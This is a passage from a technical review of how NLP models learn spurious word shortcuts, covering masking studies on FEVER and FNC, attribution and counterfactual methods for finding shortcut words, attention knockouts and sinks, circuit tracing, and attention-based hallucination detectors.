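| BERT model | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FEVER | FEVER → FEVER | FNC → FNC |
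|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 68.93% | 73.21% | 94.15% | 96.39% |
| Masked text | 54.27% | 62.99% | 91.97% | 96.22% |
| Masked text with a teacher | 73.14% | 74.58% | 89.42% | 98.89% |

Masking alone cut the transfer scores by 14.7 and 10.2 points, so the names in the text helped BERT more than they hurt it. The gains of 4.2 and 1.4 points came only with the teacher. Mithun and colleagues concede that the penalty may simply act as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They could have tested this with a student that read the original text and learned from the same kind of teacher, but they report no such model.

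Their table also lists a BERT model trained on the 2019 numbered labels, with scores of 82.31%, 53.59%, 65.85% and 46.47%. These are identical to the 2019 scores of decomposable attention, as are the scores for the heavier 2019 scheme. The second follow-up attributes the heavier scheme's scores to decomposable attention, so the rows are not evidence about BERT.

If the table's figures are accuracies, as it labels them, the improved 73.14% on FNC is about what a model would get by always answering "unrelated". The FEVER scores are not comparable with those of 2019, because the 2021 test set was a fifth of the FEVER training claims. More than half of those claims are labelled "supported", whereas the 2019 test set had equal numbers of each label.

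Mithun and colleagues also returned to attention. The BERT model trained on the original text gave 15.60% of its attention to names, and the student gave 7.44% to the labels that replaced them. They conclude that their method reduced the importance of lexical artifacts, but the figures are weak evidence for this:

- They come from a single attention head in the last layer, one of 144 in this version of BERT.
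- The two models read different text. "Mark Zuckerberg" becomes the single label "personC1", so there are fewer words for the attention to fall on even if the model treats names as before.
- There is no figure for the model that read masked text without a teacher. If its attention to names fell just as much, the fall went along with worse transfer.

The student's ten most attended words still included "said" and "according". Hanselowski and colleagues found that reporting words like these led the systems in the original FNC competition to predict "discuss" too often.

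In the second follow-up, *Students Who Study Together Learn Better*, the same researchers (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021) trained four BERT models together, one on the original text and three on differently masked versions, and penalized disagreement between each pair. They kept only the best of the four for testing. With training on FEVER and testing on FNC, the score of the standard version of BERT rose from 66.68% to 75.37%. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 73.78% to 75.51%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

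The procedure chose the model that read the original text when the training data was FEVER, and usually chose the one with numbered labels when the training data was FNC. The clear gain from FEVER to FNC therefore came from a model that had access to every name. Training alongside models that read masked text may have helped it, but the gain did not require hiding names at test time.

### Masking in newer language models

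Larger studies have since tried masking from the start of training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (*Knowledgeless Language Models*, 2026) trained pairs of small language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with numbered labels in place of names, then trained both further on FEVER and tested them on it. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had an F1 score of 86.9, and the one trained on masked text scored 94.7. Masking random words, corrupting stretches of text or shuffling names gave only marginal gains, so noisier training text alone does not explain the improvement.

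Cohen and colleagues' result is better evidence for masking than the 2019 study, in which numbered labels slightly lowered the score within FEVER. However, their models were tested in the same domain as their last stage of training. The suggested mechanism is also different. A model that has never learned facts about named people and places has to take its answer from the evidence, whereas a spurious word misleads a model through its correlation with a label.

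Masking the input of an ordinary language model has less predictable effects. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After a placeholder replaced "Europe", the model answered with a placeholder it had made up. On a medical question, masking removed all but one of the answer options, and a model that had been wrong was now right. The paper concludes that masking can improve results by chance. So even if hiding a name removes an error, the name may not have caused it.

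A sharper test would keep the trained model fixed and change one name at a time. In the pair about Kauai, an investigator could replace "Kauai" with an invented name, "Talvani", in both texts. "Talvani is the oldest Hawaiian Island" still refutes "Fiji's largest island is Talvani", so the correct answer and the link between the texts stay the same. If the FNC-trained copy's answer became correct, the name "Kauai" must have contributed to the error. The investigator would do this for every suspect name, and for other names in the same examples as a control. Neither the 2019 paper nor its follow-ups report such a test.

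### One model on two datasets

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) includes a test of this kind for sentiment classifiers. The method starts from attention weights, but it runs one BERT model on two datasets instead of two models on one dataset.

The method first ranks the vocabulary. BERT classifies a text from the vector at a special position at its start. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention that this position gives to word $j$ of text $i$ in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The method multiplies it by the probability of the predicted label, with a minus sign if that label is negative:

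$$\tilde a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \;\;\, a_{ij}\, p_i^{\text{pos}} & \text{if the prediction is positive} \\ -a_{ij}\, p_i^{\text{neg}} & \text{if the prediction is negative} \end{cases}$$

Averaging over all occurrences of a word $t$ gives $\bar a_t$. The importance score then includes a penalty for rare words, where $c_t$ is the number of occurrences:

$$\hat I_t = \log \frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{t'} \bar a_{t'}} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

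With $\lambda = 6$ and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 8.7 and a word that occurs a thousand times loses 0.9. The top 50 words for $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 10$ had only 56% in common, so the choice of $\lambda$ matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call the method not very sensitive to it. The formula also gives no score to a word whose average is negative if the total is positive, because the logarithm is then undefined. The most important words listed for film and restaurant reviews are nearly all words of praise, such as "terrific" and "excellent".

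The second step rescales the scores on each dataset to between 0 and 1 and subtracts one set from the other:

$$D_t = \tilde I_t^{A} - \tilde I_t^{B}$$

Suppose "great" scores 0.9 on both film and restaurant reviews, and "Spielberg" scores 0.8 on films and 0.1 on restaurants. The difference is 0 for "great" and 0.7 for "Spielberg", so "Spielberg" is a candidate for a spurious word in film reviews.

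"Delicious" also has a large difference between domains, because it is important in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews, but it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive. The same problem arises with the models that Chrysostomou and Aletras compared, where only the one trained on pantry goods relied on "delicious". Comparing attention across domains finds words specific to one domain, which include both shortcuts and specialized vocabulary.

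The third step is meant to separate them. For each candidate, the method finds synonyms in word vectors and two databases, substitutes them in every text that contains the word, and measures the model's accuracy again. If the model relies on the meaning of "delicious", a synonym should leave its answers nearly unchanged. If it has only learned that a particular word goes with a label, the synonym may not have the same effect. The method drops candidates whose replacement hardly changes accuracy.

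In one example, a kitchen review complained that bread went stale, and changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive. In another, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" turned a positive prediction negative. These edits show that the model reacted to the particular word, which attention weights cannot show. But some of the effect may come from odd wording or a change of meaning, since "Keep loaf I made fresh" is not good English and an iPod is not an iPhone.

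### How well the steps worked

Wang and colleagues showed people the candidate words in sample sentences and asked whether each word determined the sentiment. If it did not, they counted it as a true shortcut. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Reviews | Attention alone | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
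| Restaurants and businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

On film reviews, comparing the two datasets found almost no suspect words. Replacing words found nearly all of them, but people still rejected about two thirds of the candidates. The kitchen reviews were easy because brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex dominated the list from the start.

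The people judged whether a word is a good reason, so the percentages measure plausibility more than the model's reliance on the word. Replacing attention with integrated gradients changed the percentages little. Among the top 50 words, integrated gradients reached 34% on films and 60% on Yelp.

A harder test used biographies of surgeons and physicians, sampled so that a person's gender helped predict the occupation. Six of the top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.", and the top 50 included nine of the twelve gendered words on a list fixed in advance. Attention can thus reveal a real shortcut when the shortcut consists of a few frequent words.

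The team then masked the words that people had confirmed as shortcuts. Across six pairs of training and test domains, retraining on the masked text changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. Masking the words only at test time made almost no difference. In the biographies, retraining cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

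Wang and colleagues collected the misclassified kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut, so the model's accuracy on them was 0 by construction. They report an accuracy of 0.18 after masking at test time and 0.24 after retraining. It is unclear whether these are fractions or percentages, because the neighboring column is in percent. Even if they are fractions, at least three quarters of the errors remained when the model could no longer see the shortcut.

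### Two designs compared

| | FEVER and FNC comparison | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two, with different training data | One |
| Texts | One dataset | Two datasets |
| Examples | Errors that only the in-domain model avoids | All |
| What it ranks | Words within each example | Words across the vocabulary |
| Further test | Mask all names and retrain | Replace each candidate, same model |

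Using one model avoids a serious weakness of comparing two copies, because random starting values cannot cause a difference between datasets. However, the method does not take errors into account, so it finds words that matter more in one kind of text than in another, whether or not they cause errors. Comparing two models starts from actual errors, but it needs a good in-domain model, which an investigator may not have for a new domain.

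Both designs miss spurious words that receive little attention, because such words never become candidates for testing. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a model depended entirely on the planted articles "a" and "the" but attended to them little more than to other words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) add in *UNMASK* that comparing datasets works only if one of them lacks the shortcut, which they say is rarely true when annotators of both datasets worked in similar ways.

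Both designs also assume that differences in word importance between domains are related to poor transfer. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) tested this in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, using film, product and hotel reviews and tweets. They measured importance with integrated gradients and correlated the shift in importance between two domains with the loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.21 with a separate model for each domain and 0.007 with one model applied to both. They had only 12 pairs of domains, so a moderate true correlation remains possible, but nothing in their results suggests that a large shift predicts a large loss.

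Importance scores were of some use during training. Harkare and colleagues penalized the model for relying heavily on the quarter of the words with the highest scores. On tweets, the hardest target, the gap between training and test domains was 0.244, compared with 0.261 when they chose the words at random. This difference was about as large as the variation between random seeds, and there was no clear benefit on the other three targets.

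### Finding spurious words without attention

Other methods look for spurious words in the data or in the model's word vectors. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for pairs of similar sentences that differ in one word. "Refreshing to see a movie" was positive and "rare to see a movie" was negative, so "refreshing" probably matters. A sentence praising the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin", and both were positive, so the name probably does not. With labels of 1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word $w$ is the average difference between the $N$ sentences that contain it and their closest matches:

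$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s \,:\, w \in s} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

They trained a classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had labeled, using this estimate and the quality of the matches to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Given a random genuine word and a random spurious word, the classifier ranked them in the right order 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset.

They then removed the spurious words from a simple sentiment classifier. Performance improved by up to 20 to 30 points on sentences where those words had been misleading, but fell by about 20 points on sentences where they had indicated the right label. The second group was larger, so overall performance declined.

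This helps explain why masking has mixed effects on total accuracy. After masking, a model can lose as many correct predictions on examples where the shortcut helped as it gains on examples where the shortcut hurt.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, need neither labeled words nor a second dataset. They compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. Before fine-tuning on film reviews, the words nearest to "spielberg" in the model's vector space were names like "spiegel" and "goldberg". Afterwards they were words like "exquisite" and "remarkable". The score for a word is the average change in how positive its 100 nearest neighbors are, according to a reference classifier $f^*$:

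$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \left| f^*(n_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(n_i^{\text{after}}) \right|$$

On film reviews, people confirmed 53% of the top 50 words, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. The two studies used different people and different underlying models, so this is only a rough comparison.

Chew and colleagues also intervened on the cause they proposed. They trained a model on product reviews selected so that "book" occurred only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. The model was 53.3% accurate on ordinary reviews containing either word. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters during fine-tuning, so that the two words kept more of their old meaning, raised its accuracy to 91.3%. A model trained on reviews without the artificial correlation reached 95.6%.

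### Editing the text to test a shortcut

Names can cause errors. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor's name always appeared with praise and another's with criticism. The names were in about 0.3% of the training reviews. They then changed only the actor's name in test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the actor linked to criticism. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the actor linked to praise.

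Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect by running the model on a review with the misleading name and replacing the output of one component at a time with its output for a neutral name. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect, and the most important of them attended more to the misleading names than to random ones. Switching these heads off cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. High attention in those heads did indicate a cause for names in this model, but the researchers could establish that only by intervening. They warn that attention scores alone can be misleading.

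Ravuru and Srivastava's method extends the idea to shortcuts that nobody planted. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in one of two sentences, each as a small program that checks whether a text has the pattern. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a third checks the result. The effect of a pattern is the average change in the probability of its label $y$ between a text $x$ and its edited version $x'$:

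$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

If removing the pattern lowers this probability reliably and by more than 0.03, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut that the model uses.

On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical test. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa only six, although both had learned from the same data. One pattern, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, was strongly associated with contradiction (odds ratio 10), but neither model relied on it. So counts such as the 63% of "Clinton" examples labeled "agree" do not show that a model uses the association.

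The method also passed a test that resembles the problem of "delicious". On film reviews, it found words strongly associated with a label, such as ordinary words of praise. None of the 13 it could test had an effect when the edits kept the sentiment, because the words were good reasons for the label.

An edit can still change more than the pattern it targets. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the edit removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

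## Whether moving attention changes what large language models do

Editing a text can show that a word affects a model's answer, but not whether the attention weight on that word contributes to the effect. To test that, researchers keep the text the same and change the attention weights while the model runs. Jain and Wallace did this in 2019 with classifiers that had a single attention layer just before the output, and found that very different attention weights often gave the same prediction.

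Language models that generate text have many attention heads in every layer, and each vector also passes directly from layer to layer, so information that one head gathers early remains available later. A single attention weight should therefore matter less than it did in the classifiers. But attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so some weights must matter a great deal.

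### Attention sinks

Most of the attention in a large language model can fall on a token with no content, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the text.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, added up the attention each token received from all positions in LLaMA2-7B, much as Suntwal and colleagues seem to have done for evidence words. The tokens with extreme totals were opening tokens and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The vectors multiplied by the weights were comparatively short at these positions, as they were for the separators in BERT.

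Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way for a head to do almost nothing. Without this, the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful after many layers of mixing. A head that puts its weight on a short vector leaves the other positions nearly unchanged. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt disturbed the vectors at other positions much more when the team had removed the marker.

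Researchers disagree about whether a sink only absorbs unneeded attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two accounts of the sink, as a null position for heads with nothing relevant to attend to and as a place where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that affects the output. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), completely removing sinks lowered performance, but moderately weakening them improved it. Sinks may therefore matter to the computation, but attention to a sink is not evidence of which word in the text led to an answer.

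Attention sinks distort a list of the three most attended words. Suppose an out-of-domain model gives the opening marker 0.78 of its attention, the full stop 0.07 and "Kauai" 0.04, and an in-domain model gives the marker 0.80, "the" 0.06 and "Kauai" 0.04. The full stop is then the only suspect word, because it is the only one missing from the in-domain list. The marker is easy to leave out, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) warns that punctuation can act as a local sink. Even in DeepSeek-V4, which has a separate parameter for absorbing unneeded attention, the first token can receive a substantial share.

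Adding up the attention each token receives has another flaw in models that process text from left to right, because more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. If every position in a ten-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, and the last only 0.1.

### Raising attention to a whole class of words

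In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya tested whether extra attention to function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation) helps a model use earlier text. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function word, in every head of every layer:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\exp(e_j + b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k + b_k)}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

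In the film review "the plot drags", setting $\delta = 2$ would raise the weight of "the" from 0.09 to 0.42 and lower that of "drags" from 0.67 to 0.42. The probability of the negative label would fall from 85% to 75%, because "drags" would lose weight to "the", which contributes nothing to the prediction.

At $\delta = 2$, the largest value tested, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

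| Model | Parameters | Layers | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12 | 10 | No significant effect; largest gain 0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 16 | 2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 28 | 2 | Harm, up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 24 | 5 | Gains up to 2.82 at short distances, losses up to 1.53 at longer ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does rather than causing it. They call the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary because it comes from two seeds. They confirmed that attention had moved at a distance of five tokens but did not check other distances, and they acknowledge that attention sinks could have absorbed the change at 40 to 90 tokens, where they found no benefit. They tested four small base models on English Wikipedia text of at most 512 tokens.

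The result has two further weaknesses. The 24% increase in attention weight was small in absolute terms, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The paper also reports the effects as changes in "degradation", a term it defines as the decline of attention with distance but also uses for worse predictions, and its description of this experiment does not specify which one the team measured.

A second experiment tested whether models whose attention falls quickly with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%.

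Between 5 and 80 tokens back, average attention fell by 81.7% in OPT, 89.7% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 91.8% in GPT-2, and the models that kept more attention also retrieved better. Dangal and Shakya write that the gap between OPT and LLaMA runs opposite to what the loss of attention would predict, but their figures show the reverse. These results don't refute a link between attention and retrieval, though three models are too few to establish one. OPT's own results support the paper's conclusion better, because its success rate rose from 36% to 84% as the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back and attention to that distance fell. However, the spacing between the facts also changed.

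### Blocking chosen links

The opposite kind of experiment, which removes attention from one position to another, was called attention knockout by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Like Serrano and Smith, they set chosen weights to 0 and let the other weights increase to make up the difference, but they did this for particular links between positions, in layers throughout the model. Two of the team, Bastings and Filippova, had argued in 2020 for explaining predictions with methods other than attention.

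The experiments used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in a group of middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced the probability by 35% to 45%.

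Those are old models, and the important layers differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, unlike GPT models, early attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than the networks between attention layers do. But newer knockout studies also find that some attention links matter.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, November 2026) used knockouts to locate a shortcut based on names. Its model, Laya, is an encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses among answer options and generates no text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores it at a marker in front of the option. The team moved every name to another option's description, so that a model following the names would choose differently from one following the descriptions.

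On 320 such questions, a fine-tuned copy of Laya followed the name 66.9% of the time. Blocking the links from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut this to 16.2%. When the names were in their original places, the blocking barely changed accuracy (90.3% before and 90.0% after). Blocking the markers' links to the question or to the text had almost no effect. The questions are synthetic, but this is direct evidence that a model can use a shortcut through its attention to names.

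Khan and colleagues then compared these effects with the attention weights. Across 13 overlapping groups of four layers, average attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01. An investigator could therefore have used the weights to find roughly the right layers, but not to choose heads.

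The team also trained copies on extra examples in which some names stood beside the wrong descriptions. One of these copies followed the name on only 10.9% of all 951 questions, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned copy. But when the team blocked the links to the descriptions, the copies trained this way followed the names 56% to 58% of the time. A change in training can thus correct the answers without removing the shortcut, which the model still uses when the better evidence is blocked.

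That matters for masking, the remedy Suntwal and colleagues tried. Adding training examples that replaced names with neutral strings, a method similar to masking, left the rate at 51.6%. Moving the names worked much better, though less well on question types left out of training. A copy trained on two of the four types followed the name 9.2% of the time on those and 27.3% on the other two.

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) blocked single attention links in two or three heads per generative model. In one example, the model is asked whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American presenter, or either to speak on Feng Shui. They measured how much more readily the model picks a person, rather than "either", when one of the two has a connection to the topic. Blocking the link from that person to the topic weakened this effect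 by 9% to 23% in eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Floro and Benedetto selected heads whose attention weights distinguished prompts with a matching person from prompts without one, then tested those heads with knockouts. Blocking the same links in randomly chosen heads of the same layers changed almost nothing, and none of 400 random choices matched the effect of the selected heads. Doubling or tripling the contribution of the selected links improved accuracy on the cultural questions by one to three points.

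### Why the two kinds of test disagree

An average over all heads can hide the few that matter. Suppose three of the 512 heads in LLaMA-3.2-1B carry a name to the answer, each with a weight of 0.8 on the name. Blocking that attention could ruin the answer, but would lower the average weight on the name by only 0.0047. Adding 0.01 to the weight in each of the other 509 heads would raise the average by 0.0099, about twice as much, and might not change the answer. This is also why the attribution method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues learns a separate coefficient for every head.

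The two interventions also change attention in opposite directions. Removing a link can cut off information the model needs, whereas strengthening a link to a word the model has already read may add nothing. Dangal and Shakya strengthened the links to a whole class of words in all heads, including heads where those links served no purpose. Their result therefore does not conflict with the knockouts. It counts against treating average attention as a measure of influence, but is little help in judging particular links.

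A knockout with little effect can also mislead, because it shows only that the model did not need the direct link. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains that blocking the answer's attention to the question does not remove the question's influence, because the answer can still attend to the tokens in between, which already contain some of the question's content. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that answers questions about images kept its correct answer in 98.5% of cases when researchers blocked a colon late in the prompt from attending to the image. The tokens before the colon already contained the answer, and the colon got it by attending to them.

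*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) measured how widely models spread their attention and what happened when researchers blocked parts of the prompt. The researchers could not tell from the spread which part supported the answer, and the effect of blocking depended on which part and which layers they selected.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

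A heat map shows where a head attends, but not what the head copies from there, which is the transformed vector that the weight multiplies. With $x_q$ as the vector at the attending position and $x_k$ as the vector at the attended one, the score behind the weight and the weighted copy are

$$e_{qk} = x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

The head may copy information that has little to do with the word it attends to. Geva and colleagues found that in the upper layers of GPT-2, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" encoded words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Attending to "Man" in those layers gives the model access to all of these.

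Circuit tracing breaks a model's internal vectors into features, patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traces how they influence one another. Anthropic's earlier version treated the attention weights as fixed. It could show that a model completed "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" because it had attended to an earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended there. To explain where a model attends, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote the attention score between two positions as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. They also calculated how much each head contributed to one feature's influence on another.

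In one of their examples, which resembles fact-checking, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The two groups copy different information forward, which leads to "Yes" or "No". The team found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the right color and then compares it with the stated one.

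An average over heads could hide this completely. Suppose that with "yellow" the first group gives "banana" a weight of 0.6 and the second group gives it 0.1, and that with "red" the weights are reversed. If the groups have the same number of heads, the average weight of "banana" is 0.35 in both cases, although the answers are opposite. Comparing the most attended words would therefore show no difference.

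Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening. They left the question about the yellow banana unchanged, but suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the computation that determines where these heads attend. This shifted attention from the first group of heads to the second and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

In the example about Aunt Sally, the team had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, later heads compensate by attending to it. When they froze the attention of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. Experiments that disable one head at a time may therefore understate what each head normally does.

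*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the attended word can be. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had copied a feature for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a", and the later head responds to places that do not belong together. A heat map would show only the large weight on "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", that weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

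Heads are also hard to describe with simple labels. Another head in the same model links the parts of a year to each other, the parts of a long word to each other, and a line break to the previous one. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence that single behaviors are spread over several heads. When they limited each learned feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce a layer equally well.

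These methods are still laborious and incomplete. Kamath and colleagues explain individual scores, but the weights result from competition among all positions. They have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere, and parts of some computations remained unexplained. They studied only a few short prompts and did not compare models trained on different domains.

### Attention patterns as warnings of errors

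An attention pattern can help detect wrong answers without explaining them, as long as it differs reliably between right and wrong answers. Several detectors use this idea to find hallucinations, which are statements that the model's source material does not support. *HalluZig* (2026) describes an early measure, the lookback ratio, which is how strongly a model attends to the relevant input while answering. HalluZig instead tracks how the whole attention pattern changes from layer to layer, and it outperformed strong baselines on several datasets.

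*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduced CADMP, a hallucination detector for models that answer questions about images. CADMP combines shifts in attention between image and text with a check that masks parts of the input. The researchers trained it on one dataset and applied it to another without adjustment. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer. Guessing would give 50%. DHCP is an earlier detector.

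| Model | Trained on | Tested on | DHCP | CADMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | VOC | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VOC | POPE | 65.9% | 74.8% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | POPE | VOC | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | VOC | POPE | 71.8% | 75.5% |

On a third dataset, AMBER, CADMP scored 73.2% for errors about which objects are present and 66.4% for errors about how they relate to each other. The detector clearly learned something that carries over, but given the masking check, attention does not account for all of its performance. Moving from one collection of pictures to another is also probably a smaller change than moving from news articles to Wikipedia claims.

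Learned corrections to attention can also transfer. *MHSA* (2026) trained one for InternVL2-8B on COCO images and tested it on another image collection, Objects365. The F1 score rose from 82.77 to 90.57, almost the 90.71 reached when the correction was trained on Objects365 itself. Increasing attention to the image does not work as well. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) rewarded a model for this during training, which brought little or no gain and made results on some tasks worse.

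One reason may be that attending to the right place is not enough to produce the right answer. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, models that chose a wrong option had attended to it and to the correct option about equally. Newer detectors therefore measure more than the amount of attention. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also checks whether the model's vectors for the attended part of the image encode the object the model names. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) learns how each head normally divides its attention among the image, the instructions, the user's text and the model's own output, and looks for departures from that pattern.

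None of these detectors identifies the words that caused an error. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) is closer to the comparison of FEVER and FNC models. It compares GPT-2, which fails at a logic problem, with Gemma-2-9B, which solves it. In the first head of the last layer, GPT-2 attended strongly to "Every" and "is", while Gemma attended strongly to relevant words such as "transparent". This is weak evidence about why GPT-2 failed, because the highlighted example is a single problem, the models differ in size, design and training data, and an inactive head may also attend to words like "is".

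Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, used a sounder design for translation models. They compared each model with copies fine-tuned on clean text or on text with grammatical errors, so all the copies shared a starting point. They disabled one head at a time to find the heads that moved the vector of an ungrammatical word toward that of the correct word, and only then examined which parts of speech those heads attended to. The copies trained on errors relied more on these heads, especially in the deeper layers. For one English–Spanish model, the loss of translation quality from wrong articles fell from 0.74 points to 0.01.
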